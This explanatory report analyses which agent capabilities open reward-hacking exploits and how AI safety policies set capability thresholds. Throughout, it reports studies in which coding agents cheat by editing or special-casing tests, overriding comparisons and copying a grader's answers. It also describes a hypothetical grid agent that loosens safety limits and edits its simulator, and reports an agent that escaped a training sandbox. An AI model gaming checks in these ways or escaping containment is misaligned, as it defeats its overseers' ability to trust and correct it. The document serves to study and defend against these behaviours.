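Search can find a non-obvious route to a target, but only if the agent's available moves can reach it. With moves of 4 and 6 centimetres, every possible displacement is an even number of centimetres, so no sequence of moves ends 1 centimetre from the start, however long the agent plans.

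### What each substitution costs

The methods differ most in what it costs to double an agent's precision:

| Substitute | Cost of doubling the precision | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging repeated readings | Four times the readings | Errors that all the readings share |
| Moving something and looking again | One more look | Moves that are too coarse, or a world that changes in the meantime |
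| Prior knowledge | No fixed rate | Cases unlike the ones behind that knowledge |
| Switching between two settings | Twice the switching rate | Wear, or a result that depends on a single action |
| Planning a sequence of coarse moves | No fixed rate | Outcomes that no sequence reaches |

Larger models and longer search are therefore good substitutes when the sensor readings already contain the information the agent needs and some sequence of available actions leads to the goal. In such cases, treating optimization power as a single quantity works well, and developers can sometimes measure how much of one component replaces another, as Jones did for training and search in Hex. Otherwise, a better sensor or actuator can improve performance more than any amount of computing. A developer can check which case applies by giving the agent the true state of the world, as the RoboTeam experiments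 did. If performance then jumps, the agent either lacked information or failed to extract it, and testing a stronger model with the original sensor would show which.

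## Which axis opens the most exploitable behaviours

An agent can hack its reward only if an exploitable behaviour exists among its available policies and the agent finds it. In the four-room house described earlier, a controller with a single valve could never heat only the hallway. A controller with four valves could, but it might not find that policy in a short training run.

An agent's sensors and actions largely determine which exploits exist. Adding an action, a sensor reading or a finer set of steps that includes the old ones never removes an exploit, because the agent can still follow all its old policies. Search determines which of the existing exploits the agent finds. Model size mostly affects which exploits the agent finds too, though it also limits which policies a network can represent.

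Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into an experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave language models text games such as Wordle and a simulated file system, so an agent could make a game move or use one of eight file commands. Depending on the game, they planted a file with the answer, source code that revealed a bug, or files that exposed or altered an opponent's instructions. An agent limited to game moves could not have read the answer or touched the opponent's instructions. However, it may have been able to exploit the bug through ordinary moves, since the file system mainly makes the bug visible. Better observation can therefore help an agent find exploits as well as create new ones.

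All 12 models in the main comparison could use the same planted exploits, but they did so in anywhere from 8.5% to 28.5% of runs on average. In a separate test, models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often played several games before first reading the hidden answer, and after that they almost always read it again.

A language model may also notice an exploit and decline to use it. The measured rate of hacking therefore depends on which exploits exist, which of them the agent finds and which it is willing to use. That willingness varies with training and instructions, so it can hide or exaggerate the effect of any axis.

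### Glitches that last one frame

Video games show most clearly how precise control can open exploits. *Super Mario Bros.* runs at about 60 frames a second. Players who compete to finish it as fast as possible treat glitches as fair play. If designers scored an agent on speed but wanted it to play normally, the same glitches would be exploitable behaviours.

Some glitches work only if the player presses a button on one exact frame. Suppose a player's random timing error has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. A frame lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so the player hits the right one about 32% of the time, and a trick that needs five such inputs works about once in 280 attempts. An agent that chooses a new action on every frame can perform the trick every time. An agent that holds each action for four frames can't perform it if it needs a one-frame press. Whether the exploit is available depends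 on the control rate and not on the step size.

In a tool-assisted speedrun, the player records the inputs frame by frame on an emulator. A forum post on TASVideos, a site for such runs, describes the aim as simulating a perfect player without limits on reaction time. The fastest tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros.*, from January 2011, takes 4 minutes 54.032 seconds. The human record, from October 2026, is 16 frames slower, at 4 minutes 54.299 seconds.

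That gap was several seconds in 2011, the year after a person first finished the game in under five minutes. People closed most of it, partly by making up for their less precise control with a longer search for easier versions of the same tricks. In one example from Kotaku, a computer-assisted run saved time in level 4-2 by clipping through the top of a block. The record holder, Niftski, later got a similar gain by jumping up from underneath and running inside the wall, which is much more practical for a person.

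Tool-assisted runs don't isolate the effect of precise timing either, because their makers can also rewind and retry as often as they like, which adds search, and read the game's memory, which improves sensing.

The TASVideos post also mentions a human speedrun of a Pokémon game in which the player cuts the power and corrupts the saved file. This opens a faulty menu that leads to the game's final room. The trick skips much of the game, whereas the frame-exact tricks in *Super Mario Bros.* save fractions of a second. The gain comes from action reach, because the game's designers did not intend the power switch as a control.

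Optimizers can exploit flaws in simulated physics in a similar way. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) describe a 1998 experiment with an evolutionary algorithm for landing aircraft. The algorithm got a perfect score by applying a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and the force was recorded as zero.

In a hypothetical version, the exploit depends more on the controller's maximum force than on its step size. Suppose the simulator's counter returns to 0 at 65,536, the score penalizes the recorded force, and a normal landing takes a force of 20,000. A controller with steps of 1,000 can choose 66,000, which the simulator records as 464, and get a nearly perfect score. Steps of 1 would improve the score only slightly, by lowering the recorded force to 0. Limiting the force to 50,000 would remove the exploit at any step size. In the 2022 four-axis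 experiments, the Riverraid agents that froze their plane at the start of the level likewise needed only the game's ordinary controls.

### What coding agents can see and change

Coding agents give better evidence, because researchers can change what an agent sees and what it can alter without changing the agent. Zhong and colleagues changed the automatic tests for programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might specify a function that returns 4, while the changed test requires 5. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed must have cheated. On 349 tasks based on repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time.

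The agents cheated mainly by editing the tests, writing code that recognized the tests and treated them specially, changing how the program compares values so that every comparison succeeded, or counting calls so that the same input could give different answers.

By default, the agents could read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, cheating fell most for models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing them. Other ways of cheating still worked. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks, which did not require cheating.

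Making the tests read-only takes away an action, and hiding them takes away an observation as well. This table shows which exploits each combination leaves open:

| | Cannot edit the tests | Can edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the tests | Almost none | Replacing the tests unseen |
| Can read the tests | Special treatment of known tests, altered comparisons, call counting | All four methods |

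Zhong and colleagues did not try giving agents write access to the tests without read access. Such an agent might still make all the tests pass by overwriting them, so hiding the tests may have worked only because it also stopped the agents from editing them. The experiment therefore shows that both kinds of access matter, but not which matters more.

An extra action can also reduce hacking. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on tasks with self-contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The extra action leaves every existing exploit available, but it can give the agent an honest alternative to take instead.

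*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, also suggests that what an agent can see matters. OpenAI's o3 hacked 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to doing so. But METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that they use different supporting software, so the difference can't be attributed to observation alone.

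Willingness to cheat also differed between the two studies. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on one of Zhong and colleagues' task sets. Similar instructions had almost no effect on o3 in the RE-Bench task where METR tried them. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

Access alone does not make hacking common. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) let three commercial coding agents view and edit the tests on 154 programming problems. On the 145 clear problems, the agents hacked in 5 of 435 runs, or about 1%. On the other nine, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules, and the agents hacked in 9 of 27 runs. The files and permissions were the same, so the difference came from how hard it was to pass honestly. Gabor and colleagues also found that among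 Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the largest test of closing exploits, gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 long tasks with natural shortcuts. In one run, o3 listed the files in its folder, found the grader's precomputed answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. When Thaman removed that folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

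Four protective measures together cut hacking from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). On its own, stricter protection of the scoring process cut hacking by 41.5%, and reduced file access cut it by 36.9%. The other two measures had smaller effects, so if all four worked independently, at least 0.96% of runs would still have involved hacking. The actual figure is slightly lower, which could be chance. It could also mean that agents switch to another exploit when only one is closed, so closing all of them together prevents more hacking than the separate effects would suggest.

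Broad permissions have a similar effect on other benchmarks. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) cites an audit that found demonstrable exploits in more than 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks, and notes that hacking is easier for an agent with full administrator rights. It still recommends giving agents unrestricted access in most cases and fixing the tasks instead, since tight permissions can make a task hard in uninteresting ways.

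### More search against the same score

The cleanest experiments on search change only how much the agent searches. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. That reward is often the score from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Only n changes, so every answer the system might select was already possible when n was 1.

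Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller ones on its preferences as proxies. They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's usual distribution. For best-of-n sampling this is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the true reward followed:

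true reward = d × (α − β × d)

α and β depend on the proxy. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward rises and then falls:

| Answers compared (n) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 0 |

At first, higher-scoring answers are better. With enough samples, the system starts to find rare answers that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues chose a formula for this rise and fall in quality using up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted their results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern, described by a slightly different formula.

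Model size had much less effect than search. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started out better, but both models' true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. They tested only two sizes, but this is the most direct comparison of size and search on a flawed score.

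*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) found the problem in reinforcement learning, in those methods and in selection at run time.

How much search a proxy can withstand depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that:

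gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of preference comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the logarithm in the formula is about 8.7. Once K reaches 8.7, which takes about 16,000 samples, more search can't raise the limit on the true reward, although the proxy score may keep rising. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 12%. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward grew roughly as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the results about as well.

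Search in training also seems to increase hacking by agents. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flawed tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. Thaman found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pre-training. The model trained mainly on examples hacked in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning in 13.9%. Training changes a model's willingness to exploit flaws as well as its ability to find them, so neither comparison isolates the effect of search.

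More search at run time had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited tasks more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. The researchers designed the exploits to be easy to carry out, which may be why extra reasoning added little.

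### When a fixed objective leads to catastrophe

The experiments above mostly involve harmless cheating. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a very capable agent would do serious damage. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy that maximizes the proxy reward. The proxy depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.

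The paper measures damage against an uninformed policy, one chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but mostly harmless. A very capable robot that maximizes a random objective could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper calls a result catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold set between the rewards of these two outcomes.

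Their first theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. If a share s of outcomes is safe, a share p is attainable in any one environment, and the threshold is V, then:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

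If 1% of outcomes are safe and the threshold is 0.5, the bracketed term is about 2.3 bits. If one outcome in a million is attainable, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

Attainability accounts for nearly all of that number. The designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about, so the proxy has to pick out a safe outcome from whichever small set turns out to be attainable. There are in effect a million such sets.

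Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. Both steps depend on the agent's permission to change the limits and the simulator.

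### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe reveals nothing about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same true reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the change makes little difference if all the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable together.

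The result is very different if they are not. Suppose each group contains a million outcomes, and each outcome independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Each group then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome. The multiplier falls from a million to about 1.6, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real outcomes probably lie between these two cases, so the argument depends on how attainability varies among similar outcomes.

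The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable has nothing to do with whether it is good. But people lock dangerous equipment and back up important systems, which makes many bad outcomes harder to reach. If such precautions hold against a very capable agent, a proxy may need less information than the theorem requires.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a full description of one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But picking out a safe outcome can take far fewer bits than describing it fully. Even if only one outcome in a billion were safe, the bracket in the formula would be about 14 bits. It reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are vastly rarer, which is possible because almost all conceivable computer logs are gibberish. A proxy built on a language model may also contain information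 about human preferences from the model's training text, beyond what any comparisons provide.

Finally, the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues suggest continued learning from people as a possible remedy, and note that a model whose training has stopped may not be maximizing any such objective.

### Why some optimization can beat none

A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a weaker agent. It balances the proxy reward against staying close to a starting mix of the best uninformed policies:

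maximize λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting mix)

The number λ is the optimization pressure. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a better average true reward than any uninformed policy, as long as some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

Suppose 1,000 policies look equally good in advance. In the actual environment, 500 have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6, and 499 have a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.4. The last one exploits a loophole and has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

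| Optimization pressure (λ) | Chance of using the loophole | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 98% | −0.96 |

A little pressure mostly shifts the agent from mediocre policies to good ones, and a lot of pressure leads it to the loophole. The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't give a designer a way to find them, and the improvement may be tiny.

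It also treats capability as a single parameter, λ. If the designer removes the loophole policy by taking away a permission, the average true reward rises steadily toward 0.6 as λ grows, so no value of λ is too high in this example. Changing which actions the agent can take is therefore not equivalent to changing λ.

Wider reach can lower the minimum number of bits in the first theorem by making outcomes more attainable. An agent that could bring about any outcome would need only one safe outcome to aim for. But a lower minimum doesn't make any particular proxy safe, so we can't use the theorem to rank reach against search.

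### A tentative ranking

Action reach probably opens the most exploitable behaviours, especially when the agent can change whatever calculates its score. A single permission can create or remove a class of exploits, and its consequences can be much larger than those of letting the agent act in smaller steps. Reach is not one of the four axes, so they miss the most important property of the agent's actions.

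Of the four axes, sensing opens the most exploitable behaviours if it includes access to the scoring process, because many exploits depend on knowing what the score rewards. Such access widens what the agent can observe without making its sensors more precise. No experiment has shown that a better camera opens comparable exploits, and more accurate testing had a small effect in the 2022 COVID task.

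Search in training comes next. It strongly affects which exploits agents adopt, but it can find only those that the agent's sensors and actions allow. Model size mattered in several of the 2022 tasks but made almost no difference to overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' comparison. Actuator granularity comes last because the known examples are narrow. Finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward in the 2022 traffic task, and frame-exact glitches show that a higher control rate can create exploits.

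### The case for putting search first

A competing ranking puts search first. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy has an exploit somewhere in the full set of policies. An agent with a computer, a file system and an internet connection can reach so many policies that at least one is almost certainly an exploit, so one more permission may hardly matter. Such an agent is limited by whether its search finds an exploit.

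An example from *Super Mario 64* supports this view. A bug made one of the game's coins seem impossible to collect. Scott Buchanan, who specializes in the game, collected it in 2014, although this had been possible since the game's release in 1996. Thaman likewise expects protective measures to become less effective as models learn to find subtler exploits.

The rival ranking is more convincing for agents with broad access than for those with narrow access. A chess program that can only choose legal moves cannot edit its score, however long it searches. Which ranking applies may therefore depend on how much the agent can already do, as the interaction view implies. That view is also a reason not to rank sensing and action separately, since extra readings raise the policy count more than extra actions do, and in the password example one observation makes a million-bit channel usable.

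No experiment has compared the axes directly. A good experiment would start with a set of planted exploits, as Roth and colleagues did, including some that require reading a file, some that require editing one and some that require exact timing. Researchers would then vary reading, editing, timing, training and model size in every combination, which makes 32 agents with two levels of each. Each agent would do the tasks twice, first with instructions to work normally and then with instructions to look for flaws. The second run would measure what the agent can find, and the difference between the runs would show how much of that it declines to use.

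The axes lack a common unit, but honest performance could serve as one. Researchers could restrict the agent along each axis until its success on honest tasks fell by, say, three percentage points, and then compare how much hacking each restriction prevented.

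## What each axis implies for capability thresholds in safety policies

An agent can become more powerful without any change to its network, by getting a better view of its task or more ways to act on it. This is a problem for AI developers' safety policies, which set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. A policy also needs a rule for when to test again, because an upgrade that doesn't trigger a new test can carry a system past a threshold without anyone noticing.

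### Three company policies and one law

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, based on how much an AI system would help people make them. A third threshold, for sabotage, covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Whether a model meets this threshold could therefore depend on the job it is given.

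The fourth threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, so if effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold.

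Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Neither trigger mentions new tools, sensors or run-time budgets, so giving new tools to a model that Anthropic has already analysed might not require a new analysis. A change of use can matter, because the reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

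OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. This threshold measures the effect on researchers' work, regardless of how much the network, tools and search each contribute. The framework applies to new frontier models, to agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and to significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, including significant new features. A new tool could therefore trigger an evaluation if OpenAI judges it significant. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework gives no details of the evaluations.

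The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It tries to test models with suitable supporting software, so the results should reflect more than the model alone.

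The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Regulators can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of parameters, its types of input and output, and the tools it can use. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail on the testing rules. Its examples of trigger points for extra evaluations include training compute, run-time compute and affordances (the actions open to a model).

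| Policy | More training | More run-time compute | New sensors or data | New tools or permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | If the model becomes significantly more capable | Not named | Not named | Not named, apart from autonomous research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Every new frontier model | Not named | If a significant new feature | If a significant new feature or agent |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New models and materially better versions | Not named | Not named | Not named |
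| EU code, July 2025 | Named | Named | Partly, through tools and affordances | Named |

A developer may still test the effects of a change that its policy doesn't name. But the decision to test then depends on the developer's judgement of whether the change matters, which is what the test would show.

### Training compute

Training compute is a rough stand-in for both model size and search in training. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with 400 billion parameters reaches it after about 4.2 trillion. A legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations treats these two models alike, although one is four times as large and the other was trained on four times as much data.

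A developer knows a model's training compute before training ends, and an outsider can estimate it from the chips used and the training time. Compute also allows a simple rule, such as requiring a new evaluation after every fourfold increase. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, had this rule, with compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

Without such an adjustment, the threshold becomes a worse measure of capability over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using a ninth of the compute, far below the threshold. More reasoning at run time has a similar effect. MIRI estimates that on some tests it is worth about ten times the training compute. If so, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could perform on those tests like one trained with twice the EU's threshold.

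Compute thresholds also don't cover upgrades that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a bank account. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

### Run-time budget

A single score can't describe a model whose performance depends on how long it runs, so a developer can measure the success rate at several budgets, such as $10, $100 and $1,000 per task, and report the whole curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. A sensible trigger would be any deployment that lets users spend more per task than that budget.

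Testers have sometimes missed this axis altogether. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n sampling or step-by-step reasoning, though it judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. But the error can be large when success is rare. A model that completes a task in 0.2% of attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and an 86% chance in 1,000. The number of attempts therefore matters greatly when a misuser can recognize a success and suffers nothing from the failures.

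A budget in dollars goes out of date when prices fall, because a tenfold fall buys 1,000 attempts for the price of 100. A budget in tokens avoids that problem but can fail to reflect improvements in how the tokens are used. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, preserved reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score while lowering its costs, so a trigger based on higher spending would not have caught the improvement.

### What a deployed system can observe

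Developers could keep an inventory of everything a deployed system can read, including cameras, files, databases, messages, and the code that tests or monitors it. An inventory doesn't show how much the system would gain from better perception, but a true-state test like the one in RoboTeam can. If the agent does much better with the true state than with its ordinary sensors, any upgrade to its camera or image-reading network should trigger a new evaluation.

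Safety policies should treat an agent's access to its scoring or monitoring process as a separate trigger, regardless of how that access affects ordinary performance. An agent that can read the rules its monitor uses may become much better at avoiding the monitor without getting any better at its job.

The inventory fails when a small amount of information is very valuable. In the earlier locked-channel example, a 50-bit password opened a million-bit channel. A reviewer who ranks data sources by volume or image resolution would put a password file near the bottom. The true-state test can fail too, because evaluators have to decide in advance which facts about the world are relevant.

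### What it can do, how finely and how fast

The basic measure for actions is a list of the system's permissions that notes which effects are reversible. Any new kind of write access should trigger an evaluation, particularly access to money, other computers, physical machinery or the system's own safeguards. Policies should prioritize what a system can affect over how finely it can act, because wider reach probably opens more exploits than finer control does.

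An agent's speed matters most relative to the speed of human oversight. If a supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop the agent, an agent that acts once every 10 seconds takes three more actions in that time, while one that acts 30 times a second takes 900. The number of actions an agent can take before a supervisor intervenes is therefore a more useful measure than the control rate alone. A workable trigger is any change that raises this number so high that the supervisor could no longer undo the damage.

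An agent that can act in small steps can get around limits on individual actions. A bank might require approval for any transfer above $10,000, but an agent that can choose any amount could move $1 million in 200 transfers of $5,000. An agent that can only make transfers of exactly $50,000 would need approval every time. Limits therefore have to cover totals over an hour or a day, as well as single actions. A similar rule for machinery would limit total movement or energy.

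A list of permissions describes what the designers intended, which may differ from what the agent can do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit its reach. Permission to run code causes a milder version of this problem, because the agent can build tools that nobody listed. Evaluators can partly address this by asking the agent to get past its restrictions and recording how far it gets.

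### The dispute over one yardstick

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a much simpler way to set limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the measure a week later, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

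A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70.

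The best argument for basing limits on loss is that nobody has to know which ability to test. Pachocki believes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, and that the next ones may be abilities nobody tests for today. A limit on loss would still apply to them. Loss also reflects better algorithms, which raw compute leaves out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better basis for limits than compute for this reason.

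Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, and he published Anthropic's loss curve. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. It doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after that first stage. Developers can change the measured loss by altering the training mixture or the format of the test. And a limit on loss would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

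His comparison of OpenAI's models supports the first point. The capability index in the last column combines the results of many benchmarks:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 alike because they predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The limit would also have treated Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet alike because they had nearly the same loss, although they scored 130, 133 and 140.

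*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes another single-number measure. Its statistical model places benchmarks and AI models on one scale of difficulty and ability, so the index can score a model that hasn't been tested on every benchmark. The index reflects more of a model's training than loss does, but each benchmark result still depends on the tools and run-time budget used in the test.

Comparing loss between companies is also hard because they divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 130 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 160 tokens with an average of 0.65, the total loss is 104 for both. The models predict the passage equally well, but only the second is below a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026) argues in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that, for this reason, Anthropic's models would look closer to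 any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that part of the problem.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A subtler change would be enough to evade a limit. If a model with a loss of 0.70 gave one token in every thousand a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, its loss would rise to about 0.75. Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch obvious tricks but might find it hard to tell honest changes in training methods from gaming.

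Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties: comparisons between companies, the lack of a link to specific dangers, progress outside the first stage of training, and an unknown floor on loss. The floor exists because some text is unpredictable for any model. If it is 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes almost 40% of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 13%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore correspond to very different gains in ability.

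Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because they think it would slow progress and developers could add other limits later. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held, then use them all at once when it rose, which could cause the kind of sudden jump the limit was meant to prevent.

The two companies' positions are closer than they look. Pachocki asks for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Where they still disagree, Kaplan has the better case, because developers can often replace one source of power with another, as Jones found with training and search in Hex. Limiting one source therefore encourages them to expand the others.

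Perplexity is a reasonable measure of the first stage of training, but Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower it, and tools and sensors don't change it either. As O'Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, perplexity can't predict what an agent will do with an API key, a password that gives software access to an online service.

### Testing the model or the whole system

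A developer can apply a threshold to a model, whatever its interface, or to a model together with a particular interface.

The strongest argument for testing the model is that the developer often doesn't control the interface. Customers connect models to their own tools, and anyone who steals a model's parameters can connect it to anything. Anthropic's weapons thresholds cover both ordinary use and theft, so evaluations for them should measure what the model could do with the best interface a misuser might build. One such evaluation can also cover every weaker interface.

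Testing a model with the best interface is difficult because nobody knows what that interface is. Evaluators have only weeks to look for it, while users have years and may have techniques that didn't exist at the time of the test. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release, made this point about outside evaluators with only shallow access to the model. Testing for the best interface can also lead to excessive restrictions. A model might be dangerous with control of a laboratory and harmless as a spelling checker, but a threshold on the model would require the same safeguards in both cases.

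A threshold on the whole system tracks risk more closely and lets a developer easily reduce that risk by removing a permission. This approach fits Anthropic's sabotage threshold, which already depends on a system's access and on how much people rely on it. Anthropic has also proposed to publish how well people oversee its agents' actions, which can change while the model stays the same. This is one of three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

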